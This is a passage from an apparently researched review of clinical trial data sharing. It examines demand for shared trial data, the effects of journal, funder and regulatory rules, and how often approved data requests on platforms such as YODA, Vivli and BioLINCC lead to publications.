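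The contest did change the reward. It offered publicity, a small prize and a chance to impress the editors of a leading journal, and it drew attention to a single famous trial whose meaning doctors were debating. The students came second, which suggests that a lack of advanced training is less of a barrier than one might expect. SPRINT therefore shows that many capable people will put up with an awkward procedure when they have a good reason to. It is weaker evidence of how many would request data from an ordinary trial if the procedure were easy.

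The contest also rewarded new findings over checks of existing ones, and entrants followed that incentive. *Submissions from the SPRINT Data Analysis Challenge on clinical risk prediction* counted 29 tools for predicting patients' risks among the 143 entries. Gelman objected to the emphasis on novelty: "Maybe we have too much novelty and not enough reproducibility." But some entries did bear on the trial's original conclusion. The Boston students examined the 2,646 participants with chronic kidney disease and found that intensive treatment did not significantly improve their outcomes but raised their risk of serious side effects.

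Researchers still use the SPRINT data, which remain available through BioLINCC. *Interplay between triglyceride-glucose index and cardiovascular events in hypertensive patients* and *Association of Triglyceride–Glucose Index With Different Cardiovascular Diseases in Non‐Diabetic Hypertension*, published a few months apart in 2025, related the same blood measure to heart disease in the same 9,323 participants. Easy access to a well-known dataset can sustain demand for years, but some of the resulting papers nearly duplicate each other.

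There is less evidence on data that anyone can download immediately. Of the seven platforms Wilson and Huser examined, only the drug-abuse institute's Data Share allowed immediate download, and it held 73 datasets. In the survey by Waithira and colleagues, 44% of users had obtained data from public repositories and 15% through a data access committee. This difference could mean that committees deter people, but it may only reflect how much more data the public repositories hold.

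### Why researchers may not want the data

Of the 295 people in the same survey who had never used shared data, 53% said they had no need for it. Another 22% had been unable to find what they wanted, 12.5% had found it but could not get access, and 4% had trouble using it. Weak demand was the most common explanation, and the three obstacles together accounted for nearly two fifths. The survey reached people through conferences, professional networks and social media. Researchers with no interest in data sharing were probably less likely to answer, so the true share with no need may be higher.

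People have particularly little to gain from checking a result. Universities and funders reward researchers for publishing often, and a study that confirms an earlier result is hard to publish. Reanalysts also risk offending the trialists, and Burgwinkel and colleagues note that some trialists have called secondary analysts "research parasites". Some scientists think routine checking is a poor use of skilled people. The researchers who ran a large British trial of badger culling called such checking "a misuse of relatively scarce expertise" and said they had released their data mainly so that others could ask new questions. A later reanalysis of those data reached substantially different results, which weakens their argument but doesn't show that every trial is worth checking.

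The original team also knows the data and can start work on new questions years before anyone else. SPRINT's investigators had planned 60 papers, a third of which were at risk of being scooped by contest entrants, according to a *Nature* report excerpted by Currier in *Open-data contest unearths scientific gems*. By the time an outsider receives a dataset, the trialists may have answered the most promising questions.

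That argument has limits. If trialists have first pick of the questions because they keep the data to themselves, their advantage is partly an obstacle too. At Vivli, data owners refused 19 requests over competing publication plans, reserving questions that outsiders wanted to study. Outsiders also find more to ask about some trials. The NHLBI released data from TOPCAT, a heart failure trial, two years after the main article. Outsiders published 23 papers from it, while the original team published 14 beyond the main results.

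### Comparing easier and harder access

*Clinical trial data sharing* (Rowhani-Farid, Grewal and colleagues, 2023) compared 77 studies funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) with 77 funded by the National Cancer Institute (NCI), matched by size, cost and completion date. The NHLBI requires trials above a certain size or cost to deposit their data in its central repository. Until 2017, the NCI left the data with the research groups that had run its trials, and outsiders had to ask those groups for it. Twenty of the NHLBI studies had shared data, compared with four of the NCI studies. Outsiders had published 53 papers using data from the NHLBI studies and two using data from the NCI studies.

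The gap supports the view that obstacles reduce use. However, heart and cancer researchers may differ in other ways, and four studies are too few for a firm comparison. All 53 papers also came from six of the NHLBI's twenty studies, with 23 papers from TOPCAT. Outsiders had published nothing from the other 14 studies, although these were available through the same kind of procedure. The original teams had published 188 further papers from the twenty studies. Easier access seems to increase use of the trials that many people already want, but to have little effect on use of the rest.

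For checks of earlier results, the evidence points more clearly to weak demand. BioLINCC sends files directly to approved applicants, and the funder's staff decide on requests, so a trialist cannot block an unwelcome reanalysis. If such obstacles were the main reason people don't check results, checks should be more common at BioLINCC than on the company platforms. Yet only 7 of the 195 respondents (4%) in Ross and colleagues' BioLINCC survey had requested data solely to repeat earlier analyses, about the same low share as in the Duke count. The figure is higher in Waithira's survey, where 57 respondents, about one in six of the data users, listed "validation or reproduction" among their purposes. But they could name several purposes, and validation can also mean testing one's own prediction model on someone else's patients.

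Obstacles therefore probably explain much of the low use for pooled analyses and new questions, since many teams sought such data and failed to get them. Faster approval alone probably would not produce many more checks, because researchers would still have little reason to do them. The size of either effect is uncertain because nearly all the evidence comes from people who chose to apply or to answer a survey. A platform could measure the effect of its own procedure by letting researchers download a randomly chosen half of its trials without a proposal, then comparing how often and for what purposes they used each half.

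## Does a rule requiring data sharing produce access?

Companies choose which trials to list on a platform, and trialists who keep their own data often don't answer requests. Journals, funders and legislators have tried to limit this freedom with four kinds of rule. The weakest requires trialists to state whether they will share their data, but lets them say no. The second, a duty to share on request, requires them to send the data to anyone with a good reason for asking. The third, a duty to deposit, requires them to give the data to a central repository, which then handles requests. The strictest makes sharing a condition of publication or funding, and someone checks that the data have been shared before the article is published or the money is paid.

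Some studies of these rules count what authors declared, others count datasets outsiders could find or obtain, and a few count later publications.

### Statements of intent

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a group of editors of leading medical journals, has required a data sharing statement in every trial report submitted since July 2018. The editors had first proposed a stronger rule that would have required authors to share the patient-level data behind an article within six months of publication, according to *Data sharing in clinical trials*. More than 5,000 journals now follow the weaker rule, according to *Journal data-sharing policies and its impact in publications*.

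Danchev, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Data Sharing*, read 487 trial reports that *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in the first 21 months of the policy. In 334 of them (69%), the authors declared that they would share data. Only two datasets were publicly available on a journal's website, and both came from the same trial. Trials funded by companies had the lowest rate of declared sharing, at 61%. The rate was 57% for trials funded by companies that belonged to ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com.

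Outsiders may have been able to obtain more than two of the 334 datasets, because most authors had promised controlled access. The articles directed readers to the authors in 143 cases, to a company in 78 and to a repository in 89. The team sent no requests, so it could check only the repositories, where it found data from 17 of the 89 trials. Of the 72 missing datasets, 37 were under embargo or awaiting a regulator's approval of the product, and the other 35 had neither explanation. Some of the articles were only days old when the team looked, so a later search would probably have found more.

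Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues (2022), in *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, requested data from 65 trials published in ten leading surgical journals before the ICMJE policy and 65 published after it. They received two datasets from each group. None of the earlier articles had a data-sharing statement. Eleven of the later ones did, but six of those statements said that the data were not available, and the other five invited readers to email the researchers, none of whom the team could reach. All four datasets came from trials whose articles had no statement.

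The surgical study found no association between the policy and access, but it gives little evidence about what the policy would do if journals enforced it. Only one of the ten journals had a rule as demanding as the ICMJE's, both in December 2018 and in September 2021. The study also cannot rule out a modest effect, because there were only two datasets in each group. The team designed it to detect a rise from below 5% to above 25%, which clearly did not happen.

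Journals that require a data sharing statement usually get one. In *Data sharing statements*, Archer, Barks and colleagues (2025) found one in 96% of the clinical studies they sampled from *Circulation*, which requires it, and in 6% of those from the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology*, which had no policy. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* also required a statement, but only 7 of its 138 articles had one.

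A promise to share may not lead to more use of the data either. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* has required a data-sharing statement since 2007, and researchers traced later uses of the data from 185 trials it published up to 2017. The trialists had said they were willing to share data from 106 of these. Outside researchers published analyses of data from those 106 trials at about the same rate as from the other 79, but the estimate is imprecise and compatible with anything from half the rate of the other 79 to more than double it. Across all 185 trials, the researchers found 208 secondary analyses and 67 pooled analyses, including those by the original trialists, but no reanalyses.

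Only one of the willing teams had put its dataset directly in a repository, which may be why the promises made so little difference. The study also found 13 further uses, by entirely different authors, of data from trials whose teams had not offered to share. In 12 of these, the same drug company had funded both the trial and the later analysis, so a paper by different authors is not always evidence of independent access.

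### A duty to share on request

Many authors now satisfy a journal by promising to share their data on request. In *How did data sharing evolve in the decade since the FAIR Principles?*, Samuel and Mietchen (2026) analysed more than 6.8 million biomedical articles and found such promises in almost none of those from 2011 and in 19% of those from 2025.

From January 2013, *The BMJ* considered trials of drugs and devices only if the authors committed to sharing patient-level data "on reasonable request", and in July 2015 it extended the rule to all trials. Rowhani-Farid and Barnett tested the rule in *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* (2016), using a random sample of articles from 2009 to 2015. They obtained datasets for five (24%) of the 21 sampled trials whose authors had said their data were available, one from a public repository and four by email. Thirteen of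 the 20 trial teams they emailed never replied. For other kinds of study, which the rule did not cover, two of 29 teams that had offered data provided them.

The rule's obvious weakness was that *The BMJ* let authors decide which requests were reasonable. Its editor had written that the journal was "not in a position to adjudicate". Some authors who replied set conditions they had not mentioned in their articles, such as a contract, a possible fee or using the data only on the university's premises. One refused because the research question did not seem reasonable.

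A more persistent applicant might have obtained more data, since Rowhani-Farid and Barnett sent no reminders and did not ask the journal to intervene. Some of the sample also predates the rule, so some of the 21 teams may have been free to refuse. But a team led by Florian Naudet also failed to obtain much of the data it requested from trials in *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, which both require sharing.

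In a survey, Archer and colleagues emailed 419 authors who had promised data on request, and 137 replied. Of these, 43 said they were able and willing to share, 49 set conditions and 26 refused. The 43 willing authors were 31% of those who replied and 10% of those emailed. The abstract reports that 31% of authors "ultimately provided access", but the team had not asked anyone to send data.

### A duty to deposit

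Once a dataset is in a central repository, outsiders no longer depend on a trialist who may have changed jobs or lost interest. The closest thing to a test of this arrangement is the comparison of the NHLBI with the National Cancer Institute (NCI). Data had been shared from 20 of 77 NHLBI studies and 4 of 77 NCI studies, and outsiders had published 53 papers from the NHLBI studies and two from the NCI studies.

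Most of the 77 NHLBI studies had not shared their data, although they were required to deposit it. Rowhani-Farid and colleagues counted 20 as having shared, but found only 11 of these in the repository. They counted the other nine because they had found a link, a stated intention to share or some other sign of sharing. They did not test whether anyone could obtain the data. Repository officials told them that it had been difficult at first to track which trials the rule covered.

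The NCI total is probably too low, because private sharing leaves no public record. To look for it, the team wrote to investigators on 14 NCI studies. Two had shared their data with researchers who were pooling trials, and seven did not answer. If the uncontacted NCI studies had shared privately at the same rate, the total would be about 13 instead of 4. A similar adjustment, based on the 11 NHLBI investigators contacted, would raise the NHLBI total from 20 to about 24. This rough calculation rests on very few replies, but it suggests that the real ratio of NHLBI to NCI sharing may be closer to two to one than to five to one.

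The difference in publications, 53 against two, is also weaker evidence than it appears. Six NHLBI studies and two NCI studies had led to at least one outside paper, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The institutes also funded different kinds of work, with 36 of the NHLBI's studies being observational, compared with 24 of the NCI's. A better comparison may now be possible within the NCI, which opened a central archive in 2017 for trials published from 2015 onwards. Researchers could compare data sharing for NCI trials published before 2015 with sharing for later ones.

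### Checks before publication or funding

A journal has the most power over authors before it accepts their article. In ecology and evolution, 22.6% of 275 journals require authors to provide their data during peer review, according to *From policy to practice*. In medicine, the journal *Anaesthesia* has demanded patient-level data when authors submit a trial, but few other medical journals require this.

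Some journals outside clinical research have very high rates of sharing. *Who Funds Open Data Sharing?* (Lawrimore, Li and colleagues, 2026) used software to search 951,949 biomedical articles from January 2024 to June 2025 for signs of open data. The software found such signs in 8.7% of all articles but in 70 to 86% of those in the leading journals. The paper estimates that the true rate for *Nature Genetics* is 93%. Strict journal rules probably contribute, but geneticists also have well-established public databases and a custom of using them. Adopting the same rules would not give a trial journal's contributors that custom, and the journal would also have to protect patients' privacy.

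Funders have a harder task, because the data don't yet exist when they award a grant. Since January 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which includes the NHLBI and the NCI, has required a data management and sharing plan with every application for research that will generate scientific data. The approved plan becomes a condition of the award, according to OUHSC's guide, *data management and sharing plan*. Applicants may still limit sharing if they give ethical, legal or technical reasons. The NIH can withhold a grant if the plan is inadequate, but it learns whether the researchers followed the plan only after it has paid them.

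NIH has since changed how it monitors the plans. In October 2024 it began asking grant holders whether they had shared their data, where, and under what identifier, according to Becker Medical Library's *Updated Resources for 2026 NIH Data Management and Sharing Plan Format*. NIH (2026) reported that it had evaluated more than 1,100 plans and found most of them acceptable, either at once or after minor revisions. It then replaced most of the free text in the plans with yes-or-no questions, partly to make compliance easier to monitor. Under NIH's *Implementation Update* (2026), grant holders have been able to change an approved plan without permission since October 2026, as long as they report the change. NIH will have better records of what researchers share, but it can no longer object to a change in a plan before it happens.

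There is little evidence so far on whether the policy works. Samuel and Mietchen scored articles from 0 to 10 on how openly their data appeared to be available, and NIH-funded articles averaged 0.25 points lower after the policy than before. They point out that scores were falling across biomedicine, so the drop doesn't show that the policy failed. Their scale also gives two points to an article with supplementary files and no data availability statement, but one point to an article that offers data on request, so an author who adds such an offer can lower the score without withholding anything. Many of the articles published by 2025 must also have come from older grants, because the policy applies to applications made from January 2023.

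Lawrimore and colleagues found open data in 16.4% of NIH-funded articles, compared with 11.7% of all articles with an identifiable funder. They did not compare articles from before and after the policy, and neither study looked at trials separately. *Data Sharing for Pediatric Clinical Trials* (Narang, Ouvina and colleagues, 2023) provides a baseline for trials. It examined 213 NIH-funded pediatric trials whose grants ended in 2017 to 2019. Investigators declared their data available for 62 trials, but outsiders could readily access patient-level data for only seven of the 213 (3%). Researchers could repeat this count once enough trials under the new policy have finished.

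Some researchers doubt that they can comply with data-sharing rules. Corrales-Guerrero, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting researcher compliance*, surveyed 55 research leaders at a children's hospital in Ohio in 2024. Only 39% thought their team could meet the NIH's timetable for sharing, and 68% considered carrying out a data-sharing plan a burden. The survey covered only one hospital, and about two thirds of the people invited did not respond.

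### Comparing the rules

*Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing* (Hamilton, Hong and colleagues, 2023) combined 105 studies of sharing in medicine and health and grouped some of the results by the journal's policy. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the share of datasets that were actually available.

| Journal's policy | Authors declared data public | Data actually available | Confidence interval |
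|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing is mandatory | 65% | 33% | 5% to 69% |
| Authors must share on request | no figure | 21% | 4% to 47% |
| Sharing is encouraged | 17% | 8% | 0% to 48% |
| No policy | 17% | 4% | 0% to 95% |

Sharing is more common under stricter policies, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could be due to chance. Each figure for actual availability comes from only two or three studies. Unlike the others, the second row measures how often authors sent data privately when asked. Compliance with mandatory policies ranged from 0 to 100% across journals, with a median of 40%. The "mandatory" category also includes different kinds of rules. *Supporting open science practices at multidisciplinary scale* reports that PLOS has required public sharing since 2014 but lets authors put data in supplementary files instead of a repository.

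The type of data seems to matter at least as much as the policy. Hamilton and colleagues estimate that 57% of articles using genetic sequence data shared them publicly, compared with 1% of articles reporting trials. They counted only data that were immediately available, so the figure for trials leaves out data under controlled access. They found no studies of compliance with medical research funders' data-sharing rules.

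All this evidence is observational, since nobody assigned the rules at random. Journals that adopt strict rules may already attract authors who are willing to share, while authors who are unwilling can publish elsewhere. In comparisons over time, funders' demands, repositories and researchers' habits were changing along with the journals' policies. We therefore cannot tell from these studies how much sharing a rule caused.

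Even without a comparison group, these studies can show how far practice falls short of a rule. Sixteen of the 21 *BMJ* trials did not yield data on request. The studies also show where the rules failed. Surgical journals did not adopt the ICMJE's full requirement, *The BMJ* did not decide which requests were reasonable, and the NHLBI lost track of which trials had to submit data to it. In each case nobody made sure that the data were available, so the poor results are weak evidence that an enforced rule would fail.

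### The European Health Data Space

A European Union regulation, the European Health Data Space, will soon go further than most of these rules by giving public bodies a role in granting access. It covers data from completed clinical trials, according to *EHDS Regulation*, a guide by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Each member state must designate a health data access body by 26 March 2027. A researcher who wants patient-level data will apply to one of these bodies and work in a secure computing environment, according to a briefing note from the non-profit KEI. The records will be anonymized or, if the applicant can justify it, pseudonymized, with codes replacing patients' identities.

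The European Health Data Space has produced no results yet, and will produce none for clinical trials for several years. Most of its rules on secondary use apply from March 2029, but those for clinical trial data apply only from March 2031, according to the law firm Sidley. Many commentators expect even these dates to slip, according to JD Supra's *Preparing for the European Health Data Space*. If some countries are ready before others, researchers could compare requests and publications between them, which would be a stronger test than any comparison so far.

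## How many requests lead to publications, and what have these added?

The 2021 review that found only four approved requests for reanalyses also reported how many requests had led to results. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, YODA, Vivli and SOAR had approved 586 of the 1,201 requests they listed. Ninety-five of the approved requests (16%) had led to an article in a peer-reviewed journal, and another 42 (7%) had led to a preprint, a conference abstract or a summary on the platform's website. The remaining 449 had no public result.

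At ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, 19% of approved requests had led to journal articles, compared with 17% at YODA, 10% at SOAR and 5% at Vivli. Vivli was still new, so few of its users had had time to publish. If abstracts and summaries also count as results, YODA's share rises to 33% and ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com's to 23%.

### Papers and projects

Publication yield is the share of approved requests that have led to at least one published paper. Platforms often advertise the total number of papers instead. Suppose a platform approves ten requests, of which one leads to six papers, two lead to one each and seven lead to none. The platform can report eight papers, although its publication yield is 30%.

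The gap is nearly as wide at the NHLBI's repository. A 2017 analysis of its administrative records found that 370 investigators had requested data from at least one trial between January 2000 and May 2016. Researchers had published 277 articles using the repository's trial data, or 75 for every 100 investigators. But only 30% of the requests had led to a paper, according to *Data sharing in clinical trials*, so about 110 requests led to all 277 articles, an average of 2.5 each.

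In October 2026, Vivli reported 646 publications and 1,054 approved requests, or 61 publications per 100 requests. At most 61% of the requests led to a publication, and the share would be only about 25% if each project that published had averaged 2.5 papers, as at the NHLBI. The total may include conference presentations, because Vivli (2026) says its lists cover projects that have "published or presented" their results.

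*Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* reports that 166 projects had led to 215 publications by January 2026, an average of 1.3 per productive project. It does not give the number of approved requests, but Johnson & Johnson's *Ten years of YODA* (2024) puts it at 433 in November 2024. At YODA's usual pace of about 46 requests a year, the total would have reached roughly 490 by January 2026, which implies that about 34% of approved requests had led to publications. Approvals seem to have come faster than usual during 2024, and if that continued, the share was nearer 30%.

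| Source of data | Date | Approved requests | Papers per 100 approved | Publication yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four platforms in the 2021 review | To about 2021 | 586 | no figure | 16% |
| NHLBI repository, trials only | May 2016 | 370 | 75 | 30% |
| ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com | September 2022 | 374 | no figure | 34% |
| YODA | January 2026 | about 490 | about 44 | about 34% |
| Vivli | October 2026 | 1,054 | 61 | at most 61% |

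The NHLBI row counts everyone who requested trial data, and the ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com row counts proposals for which the data were ready to use.

### Why recent requests lower the yield

Since the 2021 review, the share of approved projects that have led to a publication has risen from 19% to 34% at ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com and from 17% to about 34% at YODA. The rise may reflect the passage of time rather than more productive researchers, because a project is counted as soon as it is approved but may take years to lead to a publication.

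Vivli's approvals show how large this effect can be. About two thirds of them are less than four years old, since Borfitz reported a total of only 342 in November 2022. For illustration, we can assume that exactly half of all approved projects will eventually publish, that none of them does so in the first year, that a fifth of those between one and four years old have published, and that after four years every project that will ever publish has done so.

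| Approved | Projects (rounded) | Assumed share with a paper | Projects with a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | 340 | 50% | 170 |
| November 2022 to October 2025 | 460 | 20% | 92 |
| October 2025 to October 2026 | 250 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 1,050 | 25% | 262 |

This example applies invented percentages to Vivli's real approvals. On these assumptions, Vivli would report a yield of 25%, although half of its projects would eventually lead to publications. If it stopped approving requests today, the reported yield would rise to 50% over the next four years. If approvals keep growing, the reported yield will stay well below the eventual yield.

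Requests for data from two large National Cancer Institute (NCI) screening trials also led to few papers. The institute opened the data to outsiders in November 2012, earlier than for most of its other trials. One trial, PLCO, tested screening for four cancers, and the other, NLST, compared two kinds of lung scan. The institute checked only whether a request was clear and feasible, and approved about 90% of requests. *Data sharing in clinical trials* reports that by October 2016, 31 of the 199 approved PLCO projects (16%) and 21 of the 214 NLST projects (10%) had led to a paper.

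Many of those projects were new, so the institute's researchers also used a Kaplan–Meier analysis, a method from survival research. For each point in time after approval, they took the projects that were at least that old and had not yet published, and calculated the share that published then. They combined these shares to estimate what percentage of projects would publish within three years if all had been running that long. The estimates were 25% for PLCO and 19% for NLST, well above the crude figures. For PLCO, the estimate was 33% for teams from the NCI or the trial's own centres and 20% for everyone else, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

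Some projects take more than three years to publish. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com's records from September 2022 give a publication status for 236 projects. The teams had published on 129 of these and expected to publish on 47. They had withdrawn 17, had not replied to the platform about 19, and had published nothing on 24 eighteen months after their access ended. The published share, 55%, overestimates the rate for all projects, because a project gets a status as soon as its team publishes but may otherwise have none until the team's access ends. In the BioLINCC survey described earlier, two thirds of respondents who had finished their projects had published them.

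These figures suggest that between a third and somewhat more than half of the projects that receive data eventually lead to a paper. That is not unusually low for medical research. According to Ross, the results of about half of clinical trials never appear in a journal, even though trials cost far more than analyses of existing data.

### Uses that leave no paper, and plans that change

Some users never intended to publish. Of the 214 approved NLST projects, 95 were for image analysis, mainly software that detects or diagnoses lung cancer on scans, and 48 came from private companies. Leaving out the image projects raises NLST's three-year publication yield from 19% to 27%. A company that uses the scans to build a better detector may help patients more than many papers would, but publication counts don't include that benefit.

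Unpublished projects matter more when teams withhold results they find dull or unwelcome, because readers then see chance findings but not the failures. Readers can use the proposals that platforms post to spot missing results and changes of plan.

Vazquez, Ross and colleagues, in *Assessment of Concordance Between Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project Data Requests*, compared 48 YODA requests with the resulting articles. No article matched its request in every detail. The overall objective matched fully in 33 pairs and partly in 13. The primary endpoint (the main outcome a study measures) matched fully in 31 pairs, and the secondary endpoints in 25. The statistical methods were broadly the same in 39. According to the abstract, the primary and secondary endpoints both matched in only one pair. This is hard to reconcile with the separate totals, because 31 and 25 pairs out of 48 must overlap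 in at least eight.

Many of these changes were probably innocent. The most common was using fewer trials than requested, which 17 teams did, some perhaps because a trial lacked a variable they needed. Changing the primary endpoint is more worrying, because a team can do so after seeing which outcome gives the more striking result. The primary endpoint did not fully match in 17 of the 48 pairs, though in some of these the team had only added an endpoint. Vazquez and colleagues recommend that authors explain in the article how they departed from their request, and that reviewers compare the two.

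### Cost per published project

The two cancer screening trials also provide one of the few estimates of what access costs. *Data sharing in clinical trials* puts the cost of building the system at about $290,000 and of running it at about $26,000 a month. Over four years that comes to about $1.5 million, or roughly $30,000 for each of the 52 projects that had led to a paper. At the three-year rates estimated above, about 90 of the 413 approved projects would lead to a paper, which would lower the cost to about $17,000 each. Storing the lung scans cost another $215,000 a year, which raises the $30,000 figure to about $46,000.

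These figures are probably too low. They leave out the time of the researchers who used the data and most of the documentation, which the trials had needed anyway. The contractor had also already built BioLINCC, so part of the work was done. On the other hand, about a quarter of the approved projects came from the institute or the trials' own centres, and someone would have had to prepare the data for those researchers anyway.

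Of the $26,000 monthly running cost, $20,000 paid for programmers who helped applicants work out what they needed and built datasets for them, and $1,000 paid for the website. The institute spent another $130,000 adapting the system to hold other studies, after which it could add each one for about $17,000. The cost of a published project therefore depends heavily on how many people want the data. These were two of the largest cancer screening trials ever run, and a platform that prepares data from hundreds of small trials nobody requests will spend more on each paper.

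### A few datasets supply most of the papers

By May 2016, researchers had requested data from 88 of the 100 trials in the NHLBI's repository, and half of the trials had received their first request within about eight months of release. But the 277 resulting articles came from just 47 trials, and only 35% of the trials had led to a paper within five years of release (AlRyalat, El Khatib and colleagues, 2021, *The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute data*).

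In July 2019, AlRyalat and colleagues made their own count of articles using data from the whole repository, including its observational studies, which follow people without assigning them a treatment. They found 1,086 articles based on 79 of the 194 datasets, and none based on the other 115 (59%). The ten most used datasets account for up to 61% of the articles, and five of those ten, including the top three, are observational studies. The most used trials were the Digitalis Investigation Group trial (76 articles), the diabetes trial ACCORD (46) and SPRINT (44).

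Some of the unused datasets were new. Coady (2018), in *BioLINCC and the NHLBI’s Vision for Data Indexing*, reports that the repository was adding 20 or more studies a year, so about 60 of the 194 datasets had probably been available for less than three years. Even if none of those 60 had led to an article, 55 older datasets had not either.

The newer counts are just as uneven. BioLINCC's *Publications* listed 2,279 papers in 2026, though these include research on stored blood and tissue samples. It listed 261 papers under SPRINT and 193 under a separate file with the data behind SPRINT's main article. This one trial accounts for 11% to 20% of the total, depending on how many papers used both files. ACCORD's count has risen to 168 and Digitalis's to 86, while about 40 datasets have one paper each. The site carries a notice that the repository is "under review for potential modification" to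 comply with the US administration's directives, so the terms of access may change.

Datasets that are easy to access can still lead to few papers. An earlier survey of the drug-abuse institute's Data Share, which offers immediate downloads, found that 51 datasets had led to 14 papers in eleven years. A trial leads to more papers when it is large, measured many things and concerns a common disease. A funder or legislator can therefore expect most publications to come from a small part of whatever it opens, but would find it hard to predict which part.

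### Which papers needed the platform?

Counting every paper based on a trial's data exaggerates what a platform has added, because the original team would have written some of them anyway. AlRyalat and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their count. Researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham took part in 240 of the 987 indexed articles, and the university was a main site for some of the studies.

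Taherifard, Hakimian and colleagues, in *Metrics of Primary and Secondary Publications of Clinical Trials*, tried to separate papers by a trial's original investigators from papers by outsiders. They took 294 Johnson & Johnson trials that YODA had listed by the end of 2021 and that had a main article. They then screened everything that had cited those articles by December 2024 for papers that used the patient-level data. They found 1,699 papers, covering 218 of the trials. The original investigators wrote 1,169 (69%), and outsiders wrote 530 (31%). About three quarters of the 1,699 papers were pooled analyses.

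Most of the outsiders cannot have obtained their data through YODA. By November 2024, a month before the search ended, Johnson & Johnson had counted only 154 publications from YODA requests. Even if all 154 concerned these 294 trials, they would make up 29% of the outsiders' papers and 9% of all 1,699. Both shares would be higher if the study counted a pooled analysis once for each trial it covered, because there would then be fewer papers than it reported.

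The study's definition of outsiders probably explains part of the difference. It classed a paper as external if the trial's primary investigators had not written it. That could include papers by company employees who had not worked on that trial, or by academics who had received data directly from the company. Such papers also came from the *Annals of Internal Medicine* trials. Taherifard and colleagues conclude that sharing through YODA "has fostered substantial scholarship", but their figures show mainly that companies and their collaborators reuse their own data heavily. Several members of Taherifard's team lead YODA or work for Johnson & Johnson, which funds the platform.

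The papers that did come from requests to YODA are more likely to depend on it, because the researchers took the trouble to apply and outsiders who write to trialists directly usually get nothing. But some of these researchers could have answered a similar question with another dataset, and others might have persuaded the company to work with them.

The NHLBI's trials allow a better test of whether access adds anything. According to Coady, the institute gives the original team a protected period by releasing a trial's data three years after the last patient visit or two years after the main article. Researchers could count the papers by the original team and by outsiders before and after release for every trial in the repository. If outsiders' papers jumped at release and the original team's did not fall, that would be good evidence that access had added something.

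### Citations and journals

Taherifard and colleagues found that outsiders' papers received a median of 3.2 citations a year, compared with 5.8 for the original investigators' later papers and 15.9 for the trials' main articles. Outsiders also published in slightly less prominent journals. These differences may reflect the quality of the outsiders' work, but the original investigators also had first choice of the questions and are often well known in their field.

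Other comparisons are slightly more favourable to papers based on shared data. In *Social media attention and citations of published outputs from re-use*, Anthony, Pellen and colleagues (2021) identified 89 papers published by the end of 2019 that used data from ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com or YODA. They matched each with another article published in the same journal at about the same time. The median number of citations was 3 for the papers based on shared data and 4 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the papers were matched by journal, the comparison cannot show whether sharing leads to papers in better or worse journals.

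The 2017 analysis of the NHLBI repository ranked 224 articles by citations against others in the same field and year. Half of them were in the top 34%. In a random sample of all articles that the institute had supported, half were in the top 29%, and the difference was not significant. Papers from shared trial data therefore seem to be cited about as often as ordinary medical research. However, citations are weak evidence of whether a paper is correct or helps patients, and Anthony and colleagues warn against using them to measure usefulness.

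### What the data made possible

Some of the papers addressed questions that nobody could have answered from published averages. Anthony and colleagues list the twenty that drew the most attention in the news, on social media and in policy documents. One of these examined whether two antidepressants still worked in patients who had no side effects. This matters because side effects can reveal to patients that they are taking the real drug, and their expectations may then improve their mood. To test this, a researcher has to know which patients had side effects and how those same patients fared, but published tables normally report the two separately.

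Another paper on the list pooled trials of ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, and found that patients who had moved to stronger biologic drugs did not benefit from also taking their older medicine. A third found that a patient's sex and weight alter the benefits and risks of two classes of diabetes drug. These findings are practical, and a company has little commercial reason to look for some of them. They come from the most noticed of the 89 papers, so they are not typical.

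The Digitalis Investigation Group trial is the best-documented case of what one dataset can add. It tested digoxin, an old heart drug, in patients with heart failure between 1991 and 1995, with US federal funding. Its main article appeared in 1997, and nobody published anything further from its data for almost five years. The NHLBI released the data between 2000 and 2002. Angraal, Ross and colleagues (2017) found in *Merits of Data Sharing* that 75 more studies had appeared by the end of 2016, 41 of them by outside investigators.

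Most of the 41 papers would probably not exist without the release, because so few appeared before it. The original investigators also published 34 studies after the release, and none in the years just before it. The release may have encouraged them, for example by giving them a clean and documented file, or they may have turned to other questions at about that time. Ross reports that the main article used a quarter of the 230 variables the trial collected, and that by 2016 researchers had used 65%. Later papers therefore used about 90 variables for the first time, and about 80 remained unused.

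One of the earliest of these papers, from 2002, found that digoxin was associated with a higher risk of death among women but not men. According to AlRyalat and colleagues, the original study had missed this difference, which bears on who should take the drug. A platform would probably have recorded the request as a secondary analysis, yet its result challenged the original conclusion for a large group of patients.

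The difference between the sexes could still be due to chance, because the researchers made the comparison after the trial had ended and sex is only one of many ways to divide the patients. Settling this would take another trial, or pooled data from other trials of the drug.

The digitalis trial is also a favourable example, because its dataset ranked fourth in the repository by number of papers, while most datasets had none. Harlan Krumholz, a co-founder of YODA, co-wrote both the 2002 paper on women and Angraal and colleagues' count of the trial's papers.

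### Use in guidelines and policy

There is little evidence that these papers have changed medical practice. Anthony and colleagues searched for policy documents that cited any of the 89 papers and found such documents for six of the papers. They tried to trace how each document had used the paper it cited.

| Paper based on shared data | Document that cited it | How the document used it |
|---|---|---|
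| Pooled analysis of two psoriatic arthritis drugs | UK assessment of another drug for the disease | Five times, including for its economic model |
| Secondary analysis of antibiotics for urinary infection | UK evidence review | Listed as excluded |
| Reanalysis of the antidepressant trial Study 329 | A report on open data | As an argument for sharing data |
| Pooled analysis of infants' responses to vaccines | World Health Organization document on tetanus | Context not found |
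| Secondary analysis of rotavirus vaccine | World Health Organization document on rotavirus vaccines | Context not found |
| Secondary analysis of side effects of a meningitis vaccine | Report on the Dutch vaccination programme | Context not found |

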